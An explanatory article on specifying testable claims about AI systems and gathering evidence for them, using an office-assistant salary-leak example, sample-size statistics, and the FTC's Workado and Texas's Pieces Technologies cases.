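# Testable claims about AI system behaviour: how to specify them and gather evidence

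## What a claim about an AI system is and how evidence supports it

Companies that sell or use artificial intelligence make many statements about how their systems behave, for instance that a chatbot protects its users' privacy or that an automated agent stays under human control. A testable claim is a statement of this sort that names the system and describes an observation that would show the statement to be false. The practice of making and supporting such claims comes from safety engineering, where the operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have for decades had to argue in writing, from evidence, that an installation is acceptable for its purpose. Engineers call such a structured argument, together with its evidence, an assurance case.

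Suppose an organisation gives its staff an office assistant that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more. The assistant reads the organisation's files, answers questions about them with links to its sources, and can send email and make payments. Its supplier says "it keeps your data private", "it tells you when it is unsure", "it backs its answers with sources" and "nothing important happens without a human". None of these statements, as worded, indicates what would count as evidence against it.

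### Claim, evidence and argument

A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is the material that establishes facts relevant to the claim, such as test results, logs or design documents. An argument is the reasoning for why those facts support the claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the terms in much the same way for AI. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, uses the same three elements for engineered systems in general, and adds that the argument gives strong reasons for the conclusion but rarely amounts to a proof, so some doubt remains.

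Suppose the supplier claims that the office assistant never shows an employee a salary record which that employee could not open directly. Without evidence, this is only a promise. If the supplier instead sends 500 test answers that contain no salaries but makes no claim, the buyer cannot tell what the answers are meant to support or whether they are enough. Even with both the claim and the answers, the buyer still needs to know whether the files in the test contained any salaries. If the supplier ran the test on a folder of product manuals, an assistant that freely disclosed salaries would also have produced 500 answers without any.

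In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) worry most about a missing argument linking the evidence to the claim, because a claim presented with plenty of evidence looks like assurance even without one. They reviewed 240 documented testing and evaluation practices and found eight underlying assumptions about the system being tested. All eight are weaker for agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing their own steps and using tools. Even if the test results are accurate and the claim is clear, the results may not justify a conclusion about the system in service. The same difficulty applies outside the military, since an AI office assistant also chooses which files to read and acts on what it finds.

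The fault in the salary test has a simple mathematical form. Write *c* for the claim and *e* for the evidence. P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend judging evidence by how well it separates a claim from its negation. One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

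[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

The value lies between −1 and 1, and zero means that the evidence makes no difference. With no salaries in the test folder, a clean run is certain whether or not the assistant leaks, so the measure is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0. Suppose instead that the folder held salary records, that the questions asked for them, and that a leaky assistant would still produce a clean run one time in ten. The measure becomes (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.82. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and in practice nobody would know it well. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against attaching numbers and accept "low", "medium" and "high". The measure is useful because applying it requires asking what the evidence would have looked like if the claim were false.

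Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about the method used to judge whether test outcomes are correct. An engineer argues that the method is sound because it performed well on the previous version of the system. This evidence would seem fairly strong if the requirements were the same, but they have changed slightly, and the old results don't show how well the method handles the changes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the evidence no weight unless more is known about what changed. A specific reason for doubt like this one is called a defeater.

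The value of a piece of evidence also depends on how strong the claim is. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that run the same diagnostic model and report the same accuracy, 94%. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, which allows a comparison with the earlier standard of care, and it logs the cases in which clinicians overrode the model. Hospital B let clinicians use the model where they found it helpful, and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only Hospital A can defend its decision to deploy. That seems right if the claim is that the model improves care. But Hospital B's evidence is not obviously weaker for the narrower claim that the model was right in 94% of the past cases examined.

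Civil aviation has done very well without explicit arguments, which is a fair objection to insisting on them. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for them. In 2015, Rushby reported that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements for the software. The committee that wrote the guideline presumably had an argument in mind, and the safety record since then supports it. But such a record helps only while new systems resemble the old ones, and an assistant that reads files and pays invoices has no comparable record.

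### Testing and evaluation

People use "testing" and "evaluation" interchangeably, but the difference matters when a supplier reports a result. Richard and colleagues use "testing" to mean generating data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and "evaluation" to mean judging that data against stated criteria.

Suppose a tester asks the office assistant 200 questions and finds that six answers cite a file that does not contain the statement attributed to it. Testing produces this failure rate of 3%. The count depends on the grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, and a stricter grader might have found eleven. Evaluation compares the 3% with a threshold, the value that separates a pass from a fail. The assistant passes if the buyer can accept 5% but fails on the same data if the buyer can accept only 1%. A supplier who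 picks the threshold after seeing the result can always pass, so somebody has to set it before the test, as Srivastava and Sah also require.

A test result does not settle whether to use the system. Richard and colleagues keep that decision separate because it also depends on need, cost and schedule, and is usually made by someone outside the test organisation. For example, an office might sensibly adopt an assistant that missed its threshold for citations if the staff were going to open every source anyway.

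It is easy to read more into a clean result than the test put there. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an undated essay, describes a charity whose AI agent reads donor records and sends email, and supposes that the agent gets through 10,000 tests without disclosing anything confidential. Someone might then claim any of the following:

- The agent did not leak in those 10,000 tests. The results establish this by themselves, provided the grader was reliable.
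- The agent passed its evaluation. This needs criteria as well as results.
- The agent will not leak in service. This needs an argument that the tests resemble the work the agent will really do.
- The agent cannot leak. No number of sampled tests gets this far. It takes a fact about how the system is built, for example that the agent has no access to the records.

The essay criticises people for moving from "it did not" to "it cannot" without noticing. This can easily happen in a supplier's brochure, because customers want to hear "cannot".

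### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained program that turns input into output, and the system is the whole product that people use. The office assistant's system includes the supplier's standing instructions to the model, the search tool that fetches files, the connections to email and the payment service, and whatever the assistant stores from earlier conversations. It also includes the permissions that determine which files and accounts the assistant can reach.

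The same weakness in a model can cause different harm depending on the system the model is part of. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), illustrates this with models' tendency to make things up. A general-purpose model might state a false historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might describe a refund policy the company does not have, and a system that can take actions might process the wrong refund. According to the guide, a strong score on a public leaderboard does not guarantee that a system is fit to deploy, because the model may still fail once a developer connects it to particular data and tools.

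Permissions show the gap most clearly. Suppose two organisations install the office assistant with the same model. In one, the assistant searches with the access rights of the person asking. In the other, an administrator has given it an account that can open every folder. The claim about salaries may well hold in the first organisation and fail in the second, and no test of the model alone could reveal the difference. Adding the instruction "do not reveal salaries" to the second installation would help somewhat, but the assistant could still open every folder. As the essay on the donor agent points out, an instruction is text that the model takes as input, not a boundary on what the system can reach.

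Systems also change after the test. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice, so the version tested in March may be gone by June. Richard and colleagues add that an agent with memory changes from week to week even when nobody updates it.

A buyer can therefore hold several good pieces of evidence that do not combine to support a claim about the system being bought. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a case from legal research in which benchmark evidence and a deployment study can each be sound but still not combine, because the system, the people or the conditions at the end of one study may differ from those at the start of the next. The buyer of the office assistant could easily have excellent scores for the model and a favourable report from another customer about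 last year's version, but no evidence about this assistant working with these files. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which works mainly from automated driving, recommends asking which claim a measurement supports, and under what conditions and assumptions, and gives this much more weight than the system's score.

### Where assurance cases come from

The UK nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its plant designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, traces their spread to other industries. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing solutions. Disasters then increased support for the idea. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough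 killed 28 people in 1974, and a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988, after which the offshore industry also had to produce safety cases. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, though this comparison cannot show how much of the fall the safety cases caused. Safety cases began to include an explicit argument in the late 1970s, when engineers had no good way to fit a reactor's computer-based functions into the narrative style of the time. "Assurance case" is a later, broader term that covers safety, security and other properties.

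Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, called on developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess as more or less likely to be true, using evidence and arguments. They took inspiration from assurance cases and complained that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with public information. Since 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute has run a research programme on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

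In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers who borrow from safety engineering tend to argue for a system's safety at the point of release, on the ground that tests found nothing wrong. They say that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the case. This criticism of developers seems correct. But the buyer of an AI office assistant may have to rely mostly on tests of the finished system and inspection of its settings, because the supplier may disclose little about how the model was built.

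### Two readings of the supplier's statements

Suppose the office manager and the head of finance have both used the assistant for three months and seen the same records. The office manager thinks the supplier's four statements are all true, while the head of finance thinks they are all false. Both are being reasonable, and they agree about everything that happened.

On the claim "it keeps your data private", the office manager points out that no file has gone to anyone outside the organisation. The head of finance remembers that a trainee asked about staffing costs and got a colleague's salary in the reply. Neither of them had considered what the supplier keeps on its own servers until a customer asked.

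The assistant does add "I may be mistaken" to many of its answers, and the office manager counts this as telling people when it is unsure. But it adds the phrase to correct answers about as often as to wrong ones, and it once gave the wrong renewal date for a lease with no warning, so the head of finance now ignores the phrase.

An AI assistant includes a link in every answer, and every link opens a real file, so the office manager agrees that the assistant "backs its answers with sources". The head of finance opened twenty of the links and found that some files supported only half of the answer, and one was a draft that a later version had replaced.

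The statement about humans produces the longest argument. The office manager considers the matter settled because no payment has gone out before somebody clicked "approve". The head of finance has two complaints. First, the assistant emailed a customer to accept a lower price before anyone had seen the message, because the supplier had classed payments as important and emails as routine. Second, the approval log shows that a colleague approved forty payments in three minutes. A human was present for those approvals, but the supplier's statement does not specify whether the human also had to read the payments.

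## Turning a vague statement into a testable claim

The office manager and the head of finance agree about what the assistant did, so more records would not settle their argument. They disagree about what the supplier's words mean, and they have to choose a meaning before any test can help. Social scientists face the same problem when they measure ideology or democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a method from political science to AI systems that generate text or images. It separates four levels:

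- The background concept is everything that people mean by a word such as "privacy".
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that somebody could observe.
- The instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers, for example instructions for graders and a rule for adding up their answers.
- The measurements are the numbers themselves.

Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". They narrow it to a few groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and then to patterns of wording, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The systematised concept is the number of such patterns in an output. It doesn't specify who counts them, because that choice is part of designing the measurement instrument. Sociolinguists know the patterns best, members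 of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest but may need more training.

Wallach and colleagues separate the definition of a concept from the instrument that measures it, so that people who could not follow a grading procedure can still argue about the definition. A supplier that goes straight from the word "private" to a test has still chosen a definition, but only its engineers are likely to find it in the test.

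### From "private" to a failure event

The conversion starts with a list of what the statement could mean. For "it keeps your data private", the list might include these:

- The assistant does not show an employee information about a colleague that the employee has no right to open.
- The assistant does not email personal information to people outside the organisation.
- An outsider cannot extract files by hiding instructions in a document that the assistant reads.
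- The supplier does not keep the organisation's files after the contract ends.
- The supplier does not train its models on those files.

An assistant could satisfy any one of these meanings and fail the rest. The last two concern the supplier's servers, so questioning the assistant would not settle them. It helps to have several people write the list, since a customer might start with the fourth meaning and an employee with the first.

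Suppose the buyer chooses the first meaning and narrows it to salaries. The next step is to name the event that counts as a failure. "The assistant reveals a colleague's salary" sounds clear enough, but two careful graders could disagree about all of these cases:

- The assistant gives a pay band instead of a figure.
- It tells one member of a two-person team what the team costs, and that member can subtract.
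- It invents a figure, which is wrong.
- It quotes a salary from a spreadsheet that somebody left in a folder open to all staff.

Under a better definition, a reply fails if it contains, or lets the reader calculate, a named colleague's actual salary, and no file the reader has permission to open gives that salary. The subtraction now counts as a failure. The pay band does not, and neither does the invented figure, which is an error of accuracy. The misplaced spreadsheet does not count either, though the colleague may well think it should.

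The last step is to choose a measure. The leakage rate is the share of tasks in which protected information reaches a recipient who should not have it. A buyer could instead count the salaries disclosed. A reply that lists forty salaries counts as one failure in the leakage rate but as forty disclosures in the count, so the buyer has to decide which measure better matches the harm.

### The claim template

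A complete claim also has to identify the system and the conditions. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for organisations deciding whether to deploy an AI agent. It requires each item of assurance to state the claim, test method, acceptance criterion, population, workload, version and treatment of uncertainty. Most of the nine fields in the template here have a counterpart in AI-GRACE.

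| Field | Entry for the office assistant | Nearest item in AI-GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Release 4.2, searching with the access rights of the person who asks | Version |
| Population of use | Requests that staff make in an ordinary month | Population and workload |
| Assumed attacker | None | Risk register, kept separately |
| Failure event | A reply gives away a colleague's actual salary, as defined above | Part of the claim |
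| Measure | Leakage rate, with each request as one task | Part of the test method |
| Threshold | At most 1% | Acceptance criterion |
| Confidence level | 95% | Treatment of uncertainty |
| Exclusions | Requests from contractors' accounts | Use case charter, kept separately |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or any change to the model, search tool or permissions | Reuse record, kept separately |

AI-GRACE puts attackers, exclusions and expiry in records separate from the claim. That is reasonable for an organisation that keeps all its records together, but a buyer who receives a single claim from a supplier needs these details in the claim itself, because a claim without its exclusions looks stronger than it is. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, builds the scope into its basic claim, which covers a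 system only "while operating within its defined scope". It also makes any declaration of assurance depend on later revalidation.

The template has no field for the test method. The method, including the choice of grader, belongs with the evidence, because the claim should stay the same when the test improves.

Nobody has shown that filling in these fields leads to better decisions. Cuneo and colleagues apply their method only to a fictional bank and say that it lacks empirical validation. The reason to fill in each field is that the verdict on the claim can depend on it.

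### Changing one field at a time

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests from the staff's logs. Fifty of them concern pay, and the assistant discloses a salary in two of those fifty. The leakage rate is 0.2%, so the claim passes. (These numbers are invented, as are the variations on them.)

If the population of use is restricted to requests about pay, the rate becomes 2 in 50, or 4%, and the claim fails on the same replies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows the same effect with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, sold with a promise of 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while another who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's mix of about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%, so the promise narrowly holds there. Both testers counted correctly, but neither used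 the customer's mix of animals.

Changing the measure also has a large effect. The buyer might care about the chance that an employee sees a colleague's salary at least once in a month. For someone who makes 200 requests in that month, each with a 0.2% chance of a disclosure, that chance is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%. This assumes that the requests are independent and equally risky, which is not quite right because some people ask about pay much more than others. Even so, the system would clearly fail to meet a 1% threshold.

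The original claim assumes no attacker. Suppose a curious colleague keeps rewording a question about pay until the system answers it. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. A colleague who learned from each refusal would probably do better.

Smaller changes can also reverse the result:

- If nine other replies gave pay bands and the failure event included bands, the rate would be 11 in 1,000, just over the threshold.
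- With a threshold of 0.1%, the original two failures would be too many.
- An assistant that leaked in exactly 1% of requests would do as well as this one in about one test in 370. That is good enough for 95% confidence but not for 99.9%.

Expiry is different from failure. If the supplier replaces the model in June, the March result stays as it was, but the claim about the new version has no evidence yet. AI-GRACE has a useful label for a component in this position, "not yet demonstrated", which it keeps separate from "absent".

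### Which evidence fits which claim

A supplier would much rather claim that a system "never" does something than that it does so "at most 1%" of the time, and the two claims need different evidence. Lee and colleagues sort claims into assertions, constraints and capabilities, and expect these categories to overlap. They also list seven families of evidence, including test results, expert judgement and formal methods (mathematical proof about a system's design). It is simpler to choose evidence if claims are sorted by their form instead.

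An invariant is a claim that something never happens, for example that the assistant never opens the payroll folder. A single counterexample refutes it, so testing is a good way to try to disprove it. But establishing an invariant takes inspection or proof, as with the charity's donor agent. Here, that means checking that the assistant's account cannot read the folder and that the assistant has no other route to the same data. Even a proof covers only the system as described. If payroll also emails a monthly summary and the assistant reads email, salaries can leak even though the proof about the folder still holds.

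Sampling is well suited to testing a claim about a rate, such as "at most 1% of requests". One failure does not refute such a claim. Wiesbrock notes that somebody can always find a picture that an image classifier gets wrong, but a customer may be content with one mistake in 10,000. The sample has to resemble the inputs the system receives in use and be large enough to test the threshold at the chosen confidence level.

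Comparative claims are claims that one system does better than another, or at least no worse. Sampling can settle these too, provided both systems are given the same tasks and the same grader. The weak point is usually the baseline. Lee and colleagues observe that new AI systems are often compared with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. For example, an assistant could leak less than last year's release and still leak every day.

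Claims about records or process concern what somebody did or what an organisation does, for example that a named manager approved every payment in March, or that the supplier deletes conversations after 30 days. The right way to test them is to inspect logs, settings and contracts. An auditor can often check every payment in a month, and may sample if there are too many. Either way, the result is only as reliable as the log, so the auditor has to find out whether entries could be missing or altered. The assistant's statement that its supplier deletes conversations is weak evidence that the supplier does so.

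Many statements need to be split before they fit any of these forms. "The assistant never reveals salaries" could become two claims. The first is an invariant about which files the search tool can open for each person, supported by inspection. The second is the rate at which the assistant reveals salaries that reach it some other way, such as through a forwarded email. The supplier then uses "never" only in the first claim, because it can defend the word there.

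### The Workado case

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that labelled text as written by a person or by AI. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate, or in some places 98.3%. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, charged that the company had no adequate evidence for these figures.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, Workado had not built the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. To detect machine-written academic text, they trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the developers, Sivesind and Winje (2023), report an accuracy of 98.2% on academic text and a recall of 99.7%, which means that the model caught nearly all the machine-written text.

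Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text but ran no tests of its own on such material. The students had published tests of the model on non-academic text. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI writing.

The missing field is therefore the population of use. It would have been roughly true to say "On academic abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT, the tool labels about 98% correctly." The advertisements also claimed that the tool could recognise writing by GPT-4, Claude and Bard, though the students had trained the model only on text from ChatGPT.

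The measure was also unclear, which caused some confusion even in the FTC's account. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said that independent testing had put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%, and an official compared the tool to a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, and the testers were the model's own developers. Accuracy also counts the human text that the model labels correctly. If the test set was half human and half AI, and the 74.5% accuracy figure came from the same run, the model must have labelled 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human text correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 53% matters to an editor who wants to catch machine-written articles, but a student who fears a false accusation should care about the other 4% of human text, which the model would have labelled as AI.

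The case ended in a settlement, in which Workado neither admitted nor denied the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence", both when it first makes a claim and whenever it repeats it. The company must keep the records behind that evidence, including:

- the test protocols and the reasons for choosing the methods and metrics
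- the test data, their sources, and how many items belong to each class
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the data suit the expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which show each kind of error separately

The record of expected uses addresses the missing population, and the confusion matrices address the unclear measure. The order also requires Workado to keep evidence that contradicts its claims, including complaints, and to notify its subscribers of the settlement.

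The order sets no minimum accuracy. Workado could presumably advertise 74.5% if it said what kind of text the figure covered and could show that the figure was sound. The order also does not require outside testing. Two advocacy groups asked for that, and the FTC replied that the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had listed a duty to describe the supporting evidence on the product's web pages, but the final order does not include it, so a customer who wants to see the evidence will probably still have to ask for it.

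### Whether a test measures what it names

The students' test seems to have been a good measure of how well the model detected machine-written abstracts, but it became misleading when Workado used it to measure how well the tool detected AI writing in general. Used that way, the test lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test result is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) explains that construct validity matters most for abstract properties such as intelligence, where a tester has to argue that the score is evidence of the property. Other properties, such as accuracy at arithmetic, can be measured directly. Privacy is an abstract property, while the salary claim concerns something close to directly measurable.

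Even the salary test can measure the wrong thing. An assistant would get a perfect score if its search tool were broken or if it refused every question containing the word "pay", because it would leak no salaries. The tester can catch this by asking the same questions from the account of a payroll manager, who is entitled to the answers. If the assistant cannot answer the manager either, its low leakage rate mostly reflects that inability rather than correct handling of access rights.

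Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how well researchers deal with such problems when they design benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a small language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each:

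- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Together these figures imply that about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it named.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

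These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases and their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 53.4% is probably too high, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the tests a supplier runs on its own product, though there is no obvious reason to expect those tests to be better.

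Bean and colleagues recommend controlling for abilities that a test requires but is not meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, so a model could lose marks for formatting on a test meant to measure reasoning. They also warn against borrowing questions for convenience. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model does with larger ones. The office assistant's buyer would make a similar mistake by taking test questions from the supplier's user guide.

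### What precision can leave out

The colleague whose salary was in the open spreadsheet could fairly object to the claim in the template. Staff learned the salary from the assistant, and most of them would never have found the file themselves, yet this doesn't count as a failure under the claim. On this view, the precise claim has replaced what people care about with something easier to count.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) makes this objection more broadly. It argues that a popular test comes to define what it measures, and that developers then build systems to do well on it. One of its examples is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic language that became an accepted standard despite known biases in the automated tool it relies on for scoring. A published test for salaries could have the same effect on a small scale, by giving the supplier a reason to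 protect salaries and neglect medical notes.

A vague statement leaves things out just as a precise definition does, but the omissions are harder to see. The breadth of "98% accurate" did not protect Workado's customers. The employee with the spreadsheet can object to the definition only because somebody wrote it down. In Wallach and colleagues' example, a colleague might notice that the chosen patterns of wording omit common slurs. The remedy is to change the definition and test again, which they expect to do more than once. In the spreadsheet example, the buyer could count any salary that the reader had not already seen, whatever the permissions on the file, which is harder to grade but still testable.

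This reply does not fully answer Branford and Kraft. People who can read a definition may still have no power to change it, and the supplier usually decides which claims to test and publish. Clear wording does not remove the supplier's incentive to choose claims that favour it. It would help if the buyer, or better still the staff whose data are at stake, defined the failure event, and if the tester kept some questions secret so that the supplier could not tune the assistant to them.

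The objection is strongest when a supplier uses one narrow result to support every meaning of the original word. A supplier that passes the salary test and still advertises its assistant as "private" has done what Workado did, though with a better test. Whether several narrow results could together justify the broad word is a separate question. Until someone answers it for this assistant, the supplier can report its salary result and say that it has no evidence yet on the other four meanings in the list.

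## How much testing a claim needs

The claim in the template is that the office assistant leaks a salary in at most 1% of requests, at 95% confidence. If the supplier sees no leak in its tests, whether this supports the claim depends mainly on how many requests it tried. The basic calculation is short, but it assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes, and usually neither is true.

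### Tests without a failure

Let *p* be the true failure rate. One request drawn at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent requests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant that leaks in 1% of requests has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them cleanly, which makes 100 clean tests weak evidence for the claim. The tester needs enough requests to bring that chance down to 5%:

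(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean tests, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

By the same rule, *n* clean tests rule out rates above about 3/*n*. The charity's donor agent, with its 10,000 clean tests, could still leak at a rate of just under 0.03%. If it sent 1,000 emails a day, that would mean about two leaks a week.

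The 95% describes the test procedure. An assistant exactly at the threshold would pass the test 5% of the time, and a worse one less often. This does not mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to tests that try to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts for this purpose, is large enough to rule out a rate of 1% but much too small to rule out 0.1%. After checking eight test suites, Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms.

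A test that allows no failures also often fails good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, completes 299 requests without a failure only 22% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same figure. A larger test that allows some failures is fairer. With 2,000 requests and up to 12 failures allowed, the same assistant passes about 79% of the time, while one at the permitted rate passes less than 5% of the time.

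### Tests with failures

When there are failures, the exact binomial method gives the upper limit. It finds the rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures in *n* tests would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* tests fail. With *k* = 0 the sum has one term and reduces to the earlier formula. Each additional failure raises the number of tests needed:

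| Failures seen | To rule out 1% | To rule out 0.1% | To rule out 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | about 630,000 |

In the invented test, the office assistant disclosed a salary in two of 1,000 requests. The upper limit on the leak rate is 0.63%, so the claim passes. For the 50 requests about pay, two leaks give an upper limit of 12%, so a claim about only those requests fails. But an assistant that leaked in exactly 1% of requests about pay would leak at least twice in one such test in eleven, so the result is not strong evidence that the rate is above 1% either. The buyer should ask for more tests about pay.

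Many reports of AI tests use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution: the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate. If there are no failures, the standard error is zero, and the interval implies that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests.

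Some statisticians prefer Wilson intervals (a better approximation than the standard one) or Bayesian intervals, and consider exact intervals wider than necessary. For a claim of the form "at most 1%", an interval that is too wide makes the system less likely to pass, which a cautious buyer may accept. The choice of interval makes little difference when the tests find no failures. A Bayesian who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 298 tests without a failure, while the exact method needs 299.

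### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is output that is incorrect or misleading. The Texas Attorney General announced an agreement with the company on 18 September 2024. According to the press release, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time, and an investigation found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals.

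To support the advertised rate at 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 graded outputs with no severe hallucinations, or about 474,000 with one. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough outputs to grade. But grading 300,000 of them would take 25,000 hours if a clinician spent five minutes comparing each summary with the patient's record.

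The calculation also depends on what the company was counting. The advertised rate, as the Attorney General quotes it, has no unit. If the company was counting statements and each summary contained twenty, 1 in 100,000 statements would correspond to roughly 1 in 5,000 summaries, and about 15,000 clean summaries would be enough. The definition of "severe" matters just as much, because a company can lower its rate by classing fewer errors as severe.

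Under the settlement, for five years Pieces must either disclose what any advertised metric means and how the company calculates it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). The settlement also bars the company from making unsubstantiated claims about accuracy.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objected that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products, carried no financial penalty and concerned only how it reported hallucination rates under a severity-based classification. It added that the industry had no common classification for such errors and that it had spent several years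 building one. This may well be true, and it makes publishing the definition more important, since a hospital could not look it up anywhere else. Neither the Attorney General's release nor the company's statement states how many summaries were graded, so the dispute does not settle whether the advertised rate was right.

### Getting more from each test

Some claims need far fewer tests if the tester chooses the test requests well. Suppose the buyer wants to show that the office assistant leaks in at most 0.1% of requests, that 5% of requests concern pay, and that no other request can lead to a leak. An overall leak rate of 0.1% then means a rate of 2% among requests about pay, and 149 tests of such requests without a leak rule out a rate that high. A random sample of 2,995 requests would be no more informative, because only about 150 of them would concern pay. The smaller number is enough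 only if other requests can't cause leaks, so the tester should try some of those too. A request to summarise the annual budget, for example, might well reveal a salary.

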